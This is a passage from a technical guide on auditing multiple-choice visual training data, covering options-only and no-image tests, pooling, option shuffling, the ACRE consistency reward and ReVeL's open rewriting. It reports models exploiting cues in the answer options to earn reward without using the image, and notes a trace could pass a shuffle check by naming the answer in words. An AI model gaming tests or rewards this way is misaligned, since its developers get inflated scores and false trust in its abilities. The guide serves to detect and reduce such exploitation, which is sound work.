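*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) reports results from this test for 27 language models on text-only benchmarks. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance. Every model trained to write a reasoning trace before answering scored higher than every model without that training. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that reasoning training caused the gap. It is still a reason to repeat the test after a training run, because the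 trained model may be able to infer more from the options than the starting model could.

They also compared MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, with MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and harder distractors. After correcting for chance, most models exploited the options less in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU, but two Mistral models exploited them more. Reasoning models exploited the options in MMLU-Pro more than other models exploited those in MMLU. Using more options and harder distractors can therefore reduce these cues without removing them.

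Even if a model scores near chance when given only the answer options, the full question may still give away the answer, because some cues depend on the question and the options together. For example, if the question asks what is leaning against a wall, a ladder or a bicycle becomes more likely. Finding these cues requires a test that includes the question text.

### The question and options without the image

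In the no-image test, the model receives everything except the picture or video. This is the most informative of the easy tests for visual training data, because the model can't have used the image to get any answer right. Piercy and colleagues ran it with Gemini 3.6 Flash on their six video benchmarks. The last column below shows the model's above-chance score without the video divided by its above-chance score with it.

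| Benchmark | Chance | Best simple rule | No video | With video | Above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 45% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 32% |
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 30% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 26% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 25% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 12% |

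Replacing the video with a black screen gave scores within 4.1 points of those with no video. When the researchers hid the question and options, leaving only the video and an instruction to reply with a letter, the model's accuracy fell to about chance. Its above-chance accuracy without the video therefore came from the text, not from favouring a letter that happened to match the answer key.

There is no agreed limit on how much the questions in a good training set can give away. But on a set like EgoSchema, where nearly half of the above-chance score remains without the video, much of the reward would go to answers that don't depend on the video.

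Removing questions that models can answer without the images does not guarantee that later models will need the images. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, excludes questions that text-only models could answer and expands the options to ten. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine vision-language models scored 33 to 51 percent on it with the images and 22 to 33 percent without them, where chance is 10 percent. Without the images, each model kept roughly half of its above-chance score.

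Eltahir and colleagues describe a filter that a developer could adapt to images. They gave three models the questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, without the passages, and dropped every question that at least two models answered correctly. The filter removed 49.7 percent of the questions. Random guessing would have removed 15.6 percent, so a developer should expect the filter to drop some sound questions by chance.

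A fourth model, which wasn't used in the filtering, still scored 33 percent on the remaining questions without the passage, compared with 25 percent for chance. The three filtering models can't be used for this check, because the filter keeps the questions they got wrong. Eight rollouts from one model are a poor substitute for three different models, because a model that makes the same blind guess in every rollout will get some questions right eight times out of eight by luck.

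A low blind score does not prove that a model uses images properly. Zhang, Cheng and Peng asked models which physical law a video had altered, with "no alteration" among the answers. Without frames, Qwen3.8-27B chose "no alteration" for 94.8 percent of the altered videos. With frames, it still did so for 63.7 percent. A developer can check for the same bias by comparing a model's answers to each question with and without the image.

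### Removing the options

The shopfront question still makes sense without its options, and the model can answer "a bicycle" in its own words. A large drop in accuracy when the options are removed suggests that they were helping the model find the answer. Some drop is inevitable, because the model can no longer guess among four letters.

Liu and colleagues measured how much guessing contributes to the difference between models' open-ended and multiple-choice scores. They added five plausible wrong options to each right answer in two benchmarks of open questions, SimpleQA and its visual counterpart VisualSimpleQA. They then compared each model's accuracy with what it would score if it solved the same questions it had solved without options and guessed blindly among the six options on the rest. On both benchmarks, the models generally scored higher than that, so the options helped them beyond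 letting them guess blindly.

Raman and colleagues make an equivalent comparison and call the excess "exploitation", which they found in nearly all of their models. A harmless explanation, that the model worked out a slightly wrong answer and then picked the closest option, accounted for only about 23 percent of the questions that reasoning models got right with the options and wrong without them.

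Many questions, such as "Which of the following statements are true?", make no sense without their options, so this test cannot be used on them. Liu and colleagues found that only 44.1 percent of the 900 validation questions in MMMU, the benchmark from which MMMU-Pro was made, stay valid without options. For a sample of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, the figure was 48.9 percent. The result therefore covers only about half of such a set, and that half may not be representative. A developer should compare the two formats only on the valid questions.

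Grading free answers is the other difficulty, and it can affect scores far more than removing the options does. On EgoSchema, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6 percent with options. When Piercy and colleagues had it answer in its own words, one judge model marked 22.6 percent of the answers correct and another marked 30.2 percent. The researchers then used a model that couldn't see the video to match each free answer to the closest option, and the score rose to 73.9 percent. Most of the apparent loss on this benchmark came from how strictly the judges compared wordings. On LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, matching recovered much less, bringing the score to 67.7 percent, compared with 84.1 percent with options.

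### Replacing the right option with "none of the above"

Another test changes only the options. The shopfront question might now offer a ladder, a broom, a surfboard and "none of the above". A model that recognised the bicycle should choose "none of the above", but one that had chosen the bicycle as the least implausible option may pick the next most plausible one.

When Liu and colleagues made this change to MMLU-Pro and MMMU, the share of responses whose reasoning trace did not match the final answer rose from 18 to 50 percent. In some responses, the trace correctly ruled out the wrong options, but the model still chose one of them. Models also often chose the letter that had been correct before the change. Liu and colleagues took this as a possible sign that the models had memorised the benchmark or its answer positions.

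If "none of the above" is always right, a model can score 100 percent by always choosing it. Raman and colleagues avoided this by substituting "none of the above" for the right option in one of every k questions, where k is the number of options, and for a wrong option in the rest. This made "none" right no more often than any other choice. When reasoning models saw only the options, they still chose "none" 55.8 percent of the time, although it was right 25 percent of the time. In their reasoning traces, the models often treated the task as a trick question.

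Models chose "none" more selectively when they were shown the question. When the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model chose "none", it was correct 85 percent of the time, but it chose "none" on only 58 percent of the questions where that was the right answer. This suggests that the model often needs to see the right option before it can reject the wrong ones. It does not show whether the model used the image, and a model may also avoid "none" because few of its training questions offered it. A developer should therefore count how often the model chooses "none" both when that answer is right and when it is wrong.

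### Pooling the options of several questions

Eltahir and colleagues developed a test called answer pooling for benchmarks with several questions about the same image, video, passage or topic. It combines the options of all the questions into one list, and the model must match each question to an option, using no option twice. Three four-option questions about the shopfront would give a list of 12, so the bicycle would appear with the options from the other two questions as well as with the ladder, the broom and the surfboard.

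For N questions and a pool of M options, the probability of guessing every answer correctly is

$$\frac{(M-N)!}{M!}$$

Pooling the options from five four-option questions gives 20 options. The probability of guessing all five answers correctly is then about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 when each question keeps its own four options. The chance of guessing a single answer correctly falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 20.

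Pooling always keeps the right option, so a model that can identify the answer should score the same as before. Eltahir and colleagues call the accuracy a model loses under pooling its "elimination credit", because the ordinary format had rewarded it for ruling out a few options. On QuALITY, the loss ranged from 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 24 for Qwen2.5-7B. The vision-language models lost 6 to 18 points on MMMU-Pro.

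The longer, more complicated prompt could also have caused the loss in accuracy. To check this, the researchers kept the pool the same size but replaced its wrong options with right answers from unrelated groups of questions. Average accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose to 79.8 percent, compared with 27.7 percent with the normal pool and 39.5 percent with ordinary multiple choice. The models could handle the format and lost accuracy only when the other options were plausible.

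Pooling can also make questions ambiguous, because an option written for one question may correctly answer another. In a check using three models, 7.5 percent of the QuALITY questions were flagged for this reason. If a training set has only one question per image, its questions would need to be grouped by topic instead.

The same method can test whether models detect a missing answer. The researchers deleted some right answers from the pool and told the models they could reply "none". On MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of medical questions with images, nine vision-language models still answered 96 to 100 percent of the affected questions. On QuALITY, models answered such questions less often when "none" was listed as an option, so results from the two formats are not comparable.

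### Training without images

The test that takes the most compute repeats the training run with the images removed or replaced by blank ones. It measures how much of the improvement the reward can produce without visual information. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) compared several such runs with training on the real images. The table gives each run's gain in accuracy over the starting model.

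| Images during training | Gain, tested with images | Gain, tested without images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | +23.8 points | +3.6 points |
| Captions instead of images | +17.1 points | +3.7 points |
| None | +13.7 points | +4.4 points |
| Grey rectangles | +12.5 points | +3.2 points |

Training without visual information produced 52 to 57 percent of the normal gain. Learning the answer format does not explain this, because the share was still 51 to 54 percent on questions where the starting model already gave an answer the parser could read.

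The last column shows the limits of running a no-image test after training. The model trained on real images gained almost nothing when the researchers removed the images at test time. A developer who ran only that test would conclude that nearly all of the improvement was visual. But the test only shows that the improvement depends on having images at test time, and training without images could produce more than half of it.

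*SeePhys Pro* (2026) found a similar effect with physics problems that cannot be solved without their diagrams. A large collection of such problems can still have regularities in its wording, formulas and range of answers, which a model can learn without seeing a diagram. The gains from blind training shrank as the researchers deleted more of the text. Normal training was still clearly better for Qwen3-VL-4B on some visually demanding benchmarks, so the images did contribute.

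A blind run can still give the model useful practice in physics or arithmetic. But if a developer wants to credit a gain to better use of images, the relevant figure is the difference between the normal run and the blind one.

### When using the options is legitimate

Some of these tests penalise a model for reasoning well. Suppose a photograph shows an object beside a shop door, but a parked van hides all of it except a spoked wheel. The model might not be sure what the object is, but it can rule out a ladder, a broom and a surfboard, which leaves the bicycle. It should be rewarded for that answer because it used the photograph to eliminate the other options.

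The options-only and no-image tests do not penalise this kind of elimination, because the model has no image to eliminate options with. Removing the options, adding "none of the above" and pooling do penalise it. A drop on these three tests shows that the model relied on the options, but not that it ignored the image.

An experiment by Piercy and colleagues partly supports the more favourable reading. They had three AI agents search videos for evidence without seeing the options, and revealed the options only when the agents had to answer. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than when the agents saw the options from the start. The agents did not need the options to decide where to look. But they could still use cues in the options when choosing an answer, so the experiment doesn't show that their choice depended only on the video.

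How much it matters that a model rules out options by looking at the image depends on what the model is for. If it will choose from fixed lists, such as factory defect categories, then ruling out options this way is part of the job. But most users don't supply a list of answers, and a model that depends on one will do worse for them than its benchmark score suggests. Ruling out the surfboard because surfboards are rare outside shops is harder to defend in a visual training set for any use, because the model earns the reward without looking at the image.

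### A worked audit

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 four-option questions from a training set and gets these results with the starting model:

| Test | Accuracy | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Complete question | 55% | 40% |
| Best constant letter | 27% | 3% |
| Options only | 31% | 8% |
| Question and options, no image | 40% | 20% |

Always answering with the same letter scores within sampling variation of chance. The options-only score is more than four standard errors above chance, so the options contain cues. The no-image score is the main problem, because the model keeps half of its above-chance accuracy without the picture.

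The developer can also use the no-image score as the guessing floor instead of 25 percent. The share of questions that the model solves by looking is then (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 25 percent, rather than the 40 percent given by ordinary chance correction. This assumes that the no-image score is the same on questions the model can solve by looking as on those it can't. If the score is higher on those it can solve, the true share is above 25 percent.

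Next, the developer finds that 450 of the questions make sense without options. The model scores 30 percent on these when it answers in its own words and 56 percent when it sees the options. Solving 30 percent and guessing the rest would give 47.5 percent, so the score with options is 8.5 points higher than guessing would explain. Some of that difference may come from legitimate elimination or from strict grading of the answers in the model's own words, and reading a sample of the responses would help show which.

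The developer replaces the right option with "none of the above" in 250 questions and a wrong option with it in the other 750. The model had answered 138 of the 250 correctly but now chooses "none" on only 90, so on at least 48 questions it had picked the right option without being able to reject the other three. It wrongly chooses "none" on 5 percent of the 750, so it has no general preference for that answer.

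Before training, the developer should filter the whole question set with several models that can't see the images, then check the remaining questions with a model that wasn't used for filtering. After training, the developer should repeat the tests on questions the model has not trained on. Suppose accuracy rises from 55 to 67 percent on complete questions and from 40 to 52 percent without the image. Among questions the model can't answer without the image, the estimated share it solves by looking has risen only from 25 to 31 percent. Most of the improvement would be in answering without the image. If the no-image score had stayed at 40 percent, the developer would still need a blind training run to find out how much of the gain came from the training images.

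## Shuffling the answer options

If a training set fails the constant-letter test, the obvious fix is to shuffle the options. Developers also shuffle options to test whether a model's answer stays the same when the order changes, and to decide how much reward a response should earn during training. All of these uses counter letter habits, such as a preference for B, but they don't change the content of the options. A model can still rule out an implausible option, such as a surfboard outside a shop, wherever it appears in the list.

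### Randomising positions in the training data

The simplest method is to put each question's options in a random order before training and update the stored correct letter to match. Each letter is then correct about equally often, so a model can't get more reward by favouring one. Blind guessing still gets as much reward as before.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, found that B was the right answer to more than 60 percent of the questions in SpuriVerse, a benchmark of photographs with misleading context. Always answering B would have beaten every system they tested, the best of which scored 56.4 percent. They shuffled the options once and gave every model the same shuffled questions.

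| Model | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering directly | 43.4% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning first | 49.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after supervised training | 38.5% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after GRPO | 46.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, answering directly | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B after supervised training | 50.2% | 40.2% |

With the answer options in their original order, supervised training seemed to improve the Llama model by 10.6 points. Only 0.4 points of that gain remained after shuffling, so nearly all of it had depended on the positions of the correct answers. The GRPO-trained model lost only 1.7 points after shuffling. Its training run was short, with 60 updates on 641 questions, so this result is weak evidence of what a long run on an uneven answer key would do.

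If training repeats questions but the program shuffles their options only once, the model can memorise that the answer to the shopfront question is B. Reshuffling for each epoch prevents this, although the model can still memorise the answer text, "a bicycle". Shuffling also can't balance the answers themselves. If "yes" is right for 60 percent of yes-or-no questions, it is still right for 60 percent after shuffling.

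An option such as "both A and B" refers to other options by position, so shuffling can make it false. If the developer has reference reasoning traces for supervised training, any option letters in them must change too. Options printed inside an image are also hard to reorder. VMMU, a benchmark of Vietnamese exam questions, normally puts the question, options and diagram in one image. Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran their shuffling test on a version that supplies the text separately.

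Datasets with a fixed list of classes have a related problem. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in which every question lists the same ten land types in the same order. Each letter always stands for the same type, so a preference for a letter looks the same as a preference for a class. Giving each question its own order separates the two and forces the model to read the list.

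### Requiring the right answer in every order

A stricter method is to ask each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and give credit only if every answer is right. *PoVisLE*, a Polish vision-language benchmark, uses a common version called circular evaluation. As *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) explains, a question with options A, B and C also appears in the orders B, C, A and C, A, B. With four options, this takes four responses per question, while covering every possible order would take 24.

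The chance of passing by luck depends on how the model guesses. The table gives it for a four-option question.

| How the model guesses | One order | Two random orders | All four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random pick each time | 25% | 6.25% | 0.4% |
| Same letter each time | 25% | 6.25% | 0% |
| One random option, kept in every order | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Option cue that is right 60% of the time | 60% | 60% | 60% |

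A model that always answers B will always fail the four rotations, because the correct option is at B in only one of them. But if a model guesses the bicycle because people often leave bicycles outside shops, it will pick the bicycle in every order. If such guesses are right 60 percent of the time, the model will pass 60 percent of the time, no matter how many orders the developer adds.

Some answers also fail the test because of ordinary randomness. A model with an independent 80 percent chance of being right in each order would pass all four only 41 percent of the time, even if it had no preference for any position. A developer should also ask the question several times in its original order to find out how much of the drop in score comes from changing the order.

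During training, this test would require a full set of rollouts for every order of the options. It would also make positive rewards rarer, because one wrong answer would cancel the credit for the correct ones.

### How much option order matters

Published measurements of order effects differ widely. *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested four mathematics models before and after shuffling the answer options. On the geometry benchmark GeoQA, MultiMath scored highest in the original order, with 74.4 percent of questions correct, but it answered only 7.1 percent correctly in both orders. The other three models scored between 57.4 and 70.6 percent in the original order and between 7.6 and 16.0 percent in both.

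Blind guessing can't explain a fall this large. MultiMath chose the same option before and after shuffling on only 8.6 percent of the GeoQA questions, whereas two random picks among four options would match 25 percent of the time. The model may have memorised a letter for each question, and the shuffle may have nearly always moved the options. The data or the scoring may also have been faulty, and Liu, Du and colleagues say such a low ratio could indicate problems with the dataset. The model's results on two other benchmarks are more plausible, falling from 48.1 to 36.6 percent on MathVerse and from 55.0 to 44.4 percent on MathVista.

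Several studies of newer models found much smaller changes. When Piercy and colleagues shuffled the options or replaced the letters with digits, Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points on any of their six video benchmarks. On VMMU, shuffling lowered mean accuracy by 0.33 points and did not change the models' ranking. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) reports average changes below one point for text-only models answering medical questions.

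But these studies compare average accuracy, which can hide many changed answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in each of two orders, but 15 of its right answers become wrong and 15 wrong ones become right. Its accuracy is still 60%, but it gets only 45 questions right in both orders. So part of the gap between the mathematics results and the later ones comes from the choice of measure. It is unclear how much comes from improvements in the models without both measures for the same models.

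Zhang counted how many answers changed when the options were reversed, using seven vision-language models that chose a letter without reasoning first. On most datasets, 3.5 to 36 percent of answers changed, and on MMMU, 30 to 45 percent did. Zhang also cites Zhu and colleagues' finding that reordering the options changed 40.8 to 66.4 percent of answers to video questions but changed the score by at most 5.8 points. Models that reason first may be less affected by the order of the options. In Ye and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 2.4 points when it reasoned first and 5.9 when it answered directly.

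Some of these changes would happen without any shuffling. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines six tasks on which a smaller model had beaten a larger one. Rerunning the tasks with the options in their original order changed the smaller model's lead by up to 11 points, and reordering the options changed it by a similar amount. The smaller model stayed ahead in all 17 runs.

A preference for certain letters also explains only part of the order effect. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that fully shuffling the options in text-only questions with 20 options changed 17.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers. Shuffling only the options the model had effectively ruled out still changed 15.3 percent. The plausible options kept their letters and positions, so letter preference can't have caused these changes. Shuffling options during training stops the order effect from consistently favouring one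 answer, but it doesn't make the model's answers independent of the order.

Scores can also be stable under shuffling even when many questions can be answered without the image. Shuffling changed Gemini 3.6 Flash's EgoSchema score by only 0.4 points, but the model answered nearly half of the questions correctly without the video. On VMMU, five models averaged 51.5 percent without the diagrams, compared with 25.9 percent by chance. Dang and colleagues attribute this accuracy to subject knowledge and to ruling out options.

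### Re-answering inside the reward

Huang and colleagues built shuffling into the reward with a method called ACRE (Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning). The model first writes a reasoning trace and an answer. The program then shuffles the options and gives them to the model with the same image, the same question and the trace it has already written. The model writes only a new answer. The two answers determine a consistency bonus, which the program adds to the ordinary accuracy and format rewards.

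| First answer | Second answer | Consistency bonus | Bonus plus accuracy point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

The run also used a length bonus. Huang and colleagues started with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had already had supervised training on the reasoning traces published with *Video-R1*. They then trained it on about 9,200 questions, half about videos and half about images, once with ordinary GRPO and once with ACRE.

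They measured consistency in two ways. For the consistency rate, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answer followed from its trace. For shuffle consistency, they put the options in a new order and had the model answer again from its own trace. The score is the share of questions on which its answer stayed the same.

| Measure | Benchmark | Supervised training | GRPO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
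| Consistency rate | MathVista | 85.2% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Consistency rate | MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Shuffle consistency | TempCompass | 5.9% | 10.4% | 17.3% |
| Shuffle consistency | MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% | 74.6% |
| Shuffle consistency | VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% | 29.6% |

Human experts checked the consistency rate on 50 questions from each benchmark and also found a higher rate for ACRE than for GRPO, at 90 versus 82 percent on MathVista and 86 versus 82 percent on MMVU. The MMVU difference is only two responses.

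ACRE also improved accuracy on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Supervised training | GRPO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 52.8% | 54.2% | 54.5% |
| MMVU | 61.3% | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| TempCompass | 69.2% | 69.5% | 71.0% |
| MathVerse | 45.6% | 46.1% | 48.1% |
| MathVista | 68.0% | 70.4% | 71.5% |

ACRE's average gain over GRPO was 2.2 points on the three video benchmarks and 1.5 on the two mathematics ones. When both methods trained only on the video questions, ACRE still scored 1.5 points higher on MathVista and 1.2 higher on MathVerse. That run took 5.6 GPU hours, 24 percent more than GRPO's 4.5. The increase is modest because the second pass doesn't generate a new trace.

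Nearly three quarters of the video gain comes from MMVU, where ACRE led by 4.8 points. Huang and colleagues chose the bonus values by comparing accuracy on MMVU, so that result is probably somewhat inflated. The other settings they tried scored between 62.9 and 64.5 percent, all still above GRPO's 60.8.

### What ACRE's reward encourages

Part of the argument for ACRE is that ordinary GRPO reinforces lucky answers. Huang and colleagues counted how often the reasoning and the answer didn't match in responses to MMVU from Video-R1-7B, an existing GRPO-trained model. Only 2.5 percent of responses combined wrong reasoning with a right answer, while 18.4 percent combined right reasoning with a wrong answer. On this benchmark, GRPO would withhold reward from right reasoning far more often than it would reward wrong reasoning.

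The 2.5 percent figure probably leaves out many lucky answers, though, because it counts only flawed traces that don't fit the answer given. When the model guessed the bicycle without using the photograph, its trace fit the answer, so the figure doesn't include that guess.

The bonus values reward sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer more than they penalize lucky guesses. A response whose first answer is wrong but whose trace leads to the right option after shuffling earns 0.9, where GRPO would give it no accuracy reward. A right first answer that fails after shuffling earns 1.9, only 0.1 less than one that passes. When Huang and colleagues raised the 0.9 bonus to 1, a right first answer earned the same whether or not it passed the shuffle. Accuracy on MMVU was still 64.5 percent, which keeps 3.7 of the 4.8 points gained over GRPO, so most of the improvement on that benchmark did not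 depend on the extra reward for passing the shuffle.

GRPO's normalisation can still make the 0.1 important. Suppose all eight rollouts answer the shopfront question correctly, but only four stay correct after shuffling. Under ordinary GRPO, the accuracy reward gives no training signal for this group. Under ACRE, if the other rewards are equal, the four consistent rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, because normalisation scales up the only difference in reward within the group. ACRE therefore trains consistency most clearly on questions the model already answers correctly.

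The check can still reject a sound trace because of its last sentence. Suppose a trace correctly describes the bicycle and ends with "so the answer is B". After the shuffle, B is a ladder and C is the bicycle. If the model follows that sentence, it answers B again and fails. A model can avoid this by ending with "so the answer is the bicycle", which improves shuffle consistency without improving the reasoning. Huang and colleagues attribute the supervised model's low shuffle consistency to endings that name a letter. A developer could remove the final letter from the trace before asking again, to see how much of the inconsistency remains.

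Unsound traces can pass too. The trace with the bicycle guess has the answer in words, so the model will choose the bicycle in any order and earn the full bonus. An empty trace, with only a statement that the model will examine the image carefully, can also pass because the model sees the photograph again when it gives its second answer. The check detects answers that depend on the order of the options, but it doesn't test whether the trace supports the answer.

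Huang and colleagues also argue that rewarding lucky answers makes models more sensitive to option order. Their measurements don't support this, because GRPO raised shuffle consistency above the supervised model's level on all three benchmarks. It lowered a different measure, the consistency rate. The table has no figures for the model before supervised training, so we can't tell from it how much of the order sensitivity came from that training.

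The ACRE experiments lack a useful comparison with ordinary GRPO that reshuffles the answer options each time a question appears. That run would take almost no extra compute and would show how much ACRE adds to plain shuffling.

### Comparing options by content

A check like this needs to compare the options' content rather than their letters. If the bicycle moves from B to C, a model that answers B and then C has given the same answer twice, but a program that compared letters would record a disagreement. Under ACRE's rules, two right answers recorded as disagreeing fit none of the rewarded cases, so the best possible response would get no bonus. In Huang and colleagues' notation, the stored answer is a member of the option set, which implies a comparison by content.

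The distinction also affects how to read the shuffle-consistency scores. A model that repeated its letter after a fully random shuffle of four options would still choose the same option 25 percent of the time. The supervised model scored well below that on VideoMME, which has four options per question, at 12.5 percent. The shuffle may nearly always have moved the chosen option, or the program may have failed to read some second answers. If the program had compared letters, a low score could instead mean that the model was correctly following the content.

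*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes a text-only method that compares answers by meaning. It samples complete responses under each order of the options, so every reasoning trace is written for the order it is used with. On two-choice judging tasks, it pairs responses from the two orders and adds a reward of +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, before weighting. This reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a guess that stays the same in both orders earns it in full. A separate correctness reward has to discourage consistent wrong answers.

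*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* describes a check that slightly alters the image and resamples parts of the trace instead of shuffling the options.

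## Rewriting questions as open ones, or making the wrong options harder

Even when the options are shuffled, a model can rule out the surfboard because surfboards are rare outside shops. A developer can remove that cue by dropping the options, so that the model has to produce "a bicycle" itself, or by keeping four options but replacing the surfboard with something the model might mistake for the answer. Published experiments support both changes, but they used different models, data and tests.

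### How ReVeL rewrites a question

Deleting the options leaves only about half of the questions in a typical benchmark answerable. Liu and colleagues therefore built a pipeline called ReVeL (Rewrite and Verify by LLM), which chooses a new form for each question according to how a program could check the answer. A simple rule first picks out the questions with numerical answers. A language model then sorts the others into those with a keyword answer, those that need a short free answer and those that make no sense without their options. Each type has its own rewriting prompt. These are examples from the paper, shortened:

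| Type | Original question | Rewritten question | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Find a refrigeration cycle's coefficient of performance and power, with options such as "4.87, 30.8 kW" | The same, asking for two numbers separated by a comma, with the power in kilowatts | 4.87, 30.8 |
| Keyword | Who made the vehicle in the picture? (five options) | The same, without options | BMW, Bayerische Motoren Werke or BMW AG |
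| True/false list | Predict what the car carrying the camera will do (five options) | Mark each of the five statements true or false | True, False, False, False, False |
| Open | "Goya created this work while…" (four options) | What professional position did Goya hold when he created this work? | Working as the court painter to the king of Spain |

The prompt for numeric answers moves the unit from the answer to the question, so a program only has to compare numbers. The prompt for keywords lists every acceptable variant, so "bike" would count as well as "bicycle" for the shopfront question. A language model judges only the free-form answers.

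Rewriting a question can introduce a new cue. The original options about Goya included political exile and studying in Rome. The rewritten question asks for his "professional position", which makes both less likely, a hint that the original stem did not contain.

Liu and colleagues rewrote four benchmarks this way: the physics and chemistry parts of EMMA, a test of reasoning about scientific images; MMMU; MME-RealWorld, which uses real-world photographs; and the text-only MMLU-Pro.

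| Benchmark | Number | Keyword | True/false list | Open, needs a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 39.0% | 6.6% | 50.3% | 4.1% |
| MMMU | 31.3% | 33.5% | 18.2% | 17.0% |
| MME-RealWorld | 3.3% | 55.7% | 12.6% | 28.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7% | 19.6% | 19.9% | 20.8% |

A program can therefore check answers to 72 to 96 percent of the rewritten questions without a judging model. EMMA's figure depends heavily on true/false lists, partly because the researchers used them for questions about chemical structures written as strings of symbols, which a judging model might get wrong.

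The ReVeL paper tested its scoring, a mixture of rules and judging, against a language model that judged everything, using 600 responses from three models. ReVeL scored 98.5 percent of the responses correctly and the judge 97.3 percent, a difference of about seven responses. ReVeL accepted 0.3 percent of wrong answers and the judge 2.0 percent. This second difference matters more for training, because the update reinforces every wrong answer the scorer accepts.

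The rules scored 96.0 percent on MMMU, against 97.3 percent for the judge, because they rejected some right answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of the range "1.30 ~ 40.45", which a model can also write with a dash, "to" or "between", and no list of variants can cover every possible form. The 600 responses also came from models that had not trained against this scorer, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the scorer would be with a model that had learned its weaknesses.

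### What training on rewritten questions changed

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B with GRPO on questions from ViRL, a collection of visual reasoning problems. They compared training on the original multiple-choice questions with training on the rewritten ones, and repeated both runs with ViRL's original open questions added. The table shows average accuracy on the four benchmarks in both multiple-choice and rewritten form.

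| Training data | 3B, multiple choice | 3B, open | 7B, multiple choice | 7B, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Multiple choice and original open | 41.8% | 21.8% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Rewritten | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |
| Rewritten and original open | 40.9% | 27.2% | 46.5% | 33.0% |

Training on multiple choice raised the 7B model's multiple-choice score by 4.1 points and lowered its open score by 3.8. When trained on rewritten versions of the same questions, the model scored one point lower on multiple choice, but its open score rose to 34.0. The paper's headline gain of about six points from the rewritten data is relative to no training (5.5 points for the 7B model and 6.7 for the 3B).

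The multiple-choice data with open questions added is a better comparison for developers, because many training sets already contain both types. Adding the open questions removed the loss in accuracy on open questions for both models. The rewritten data still did better, by 4.5 points for the 7B model and 6.2 for the 3B. Rewriting a second collection, Mixed-R1, also helped, with average scores on open questions of 32.4 percent for the 7B model and 29.0 for the 3B.

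### Why there are two sets of open scores

Liu and colleagues also report much lower open scores from an earlier experiment in the same paper. Before training, the 7B model scored 21.4 percent on open MMMU in that experiment, but 31.9 percent in the comparison above. The earlier experiment used only the MMMU questions that still make sense without options, and removed the options. The later one used the whole benchmark after rewriting, including the true/false lists. The rewritten questions also state the required unit, and several spellings of an answer count as correct, which probably makes it easier to get an answer marked right.

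The two sets also disagree about how much multiple-choice training harms open answering. This table shows the change in open accuracy after that training.

| Model and benchmark | Options removed | Rewritten by ReVeL |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, MMMU | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| 7B, MMMU | −4.3 | −6.6 |
| 3B, MMLU-Pro | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | −6.6 |

The loss is larger on the rewritten questions in every row, and for the 7B model on MMLU-Pro almost all of it disappears when the options are removed. If training on letters had damaged the model's knowledge or reasoning, the damage should have appeared in both tests. Part of the loss may instead come from the answer layouts. A model trained to answer only with single letters may be worse at writing two numbers separated by a comma, or a row of true and false values.

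In an experiment with another training recipe, a model learned to give terse answers to everything, including open-ended requests. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500,000 visual questions that included no captioning or other open-ended requests. Its average score on three benchmarks of such requests fell from 64.8 to 26.8 as a result. Better instructions in the prompt and a different answer format raised the score to 47.7 without any open-ended training. Adding open-ended requests to the training data raised it to 70.6.

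### A true/false list can still be guessed

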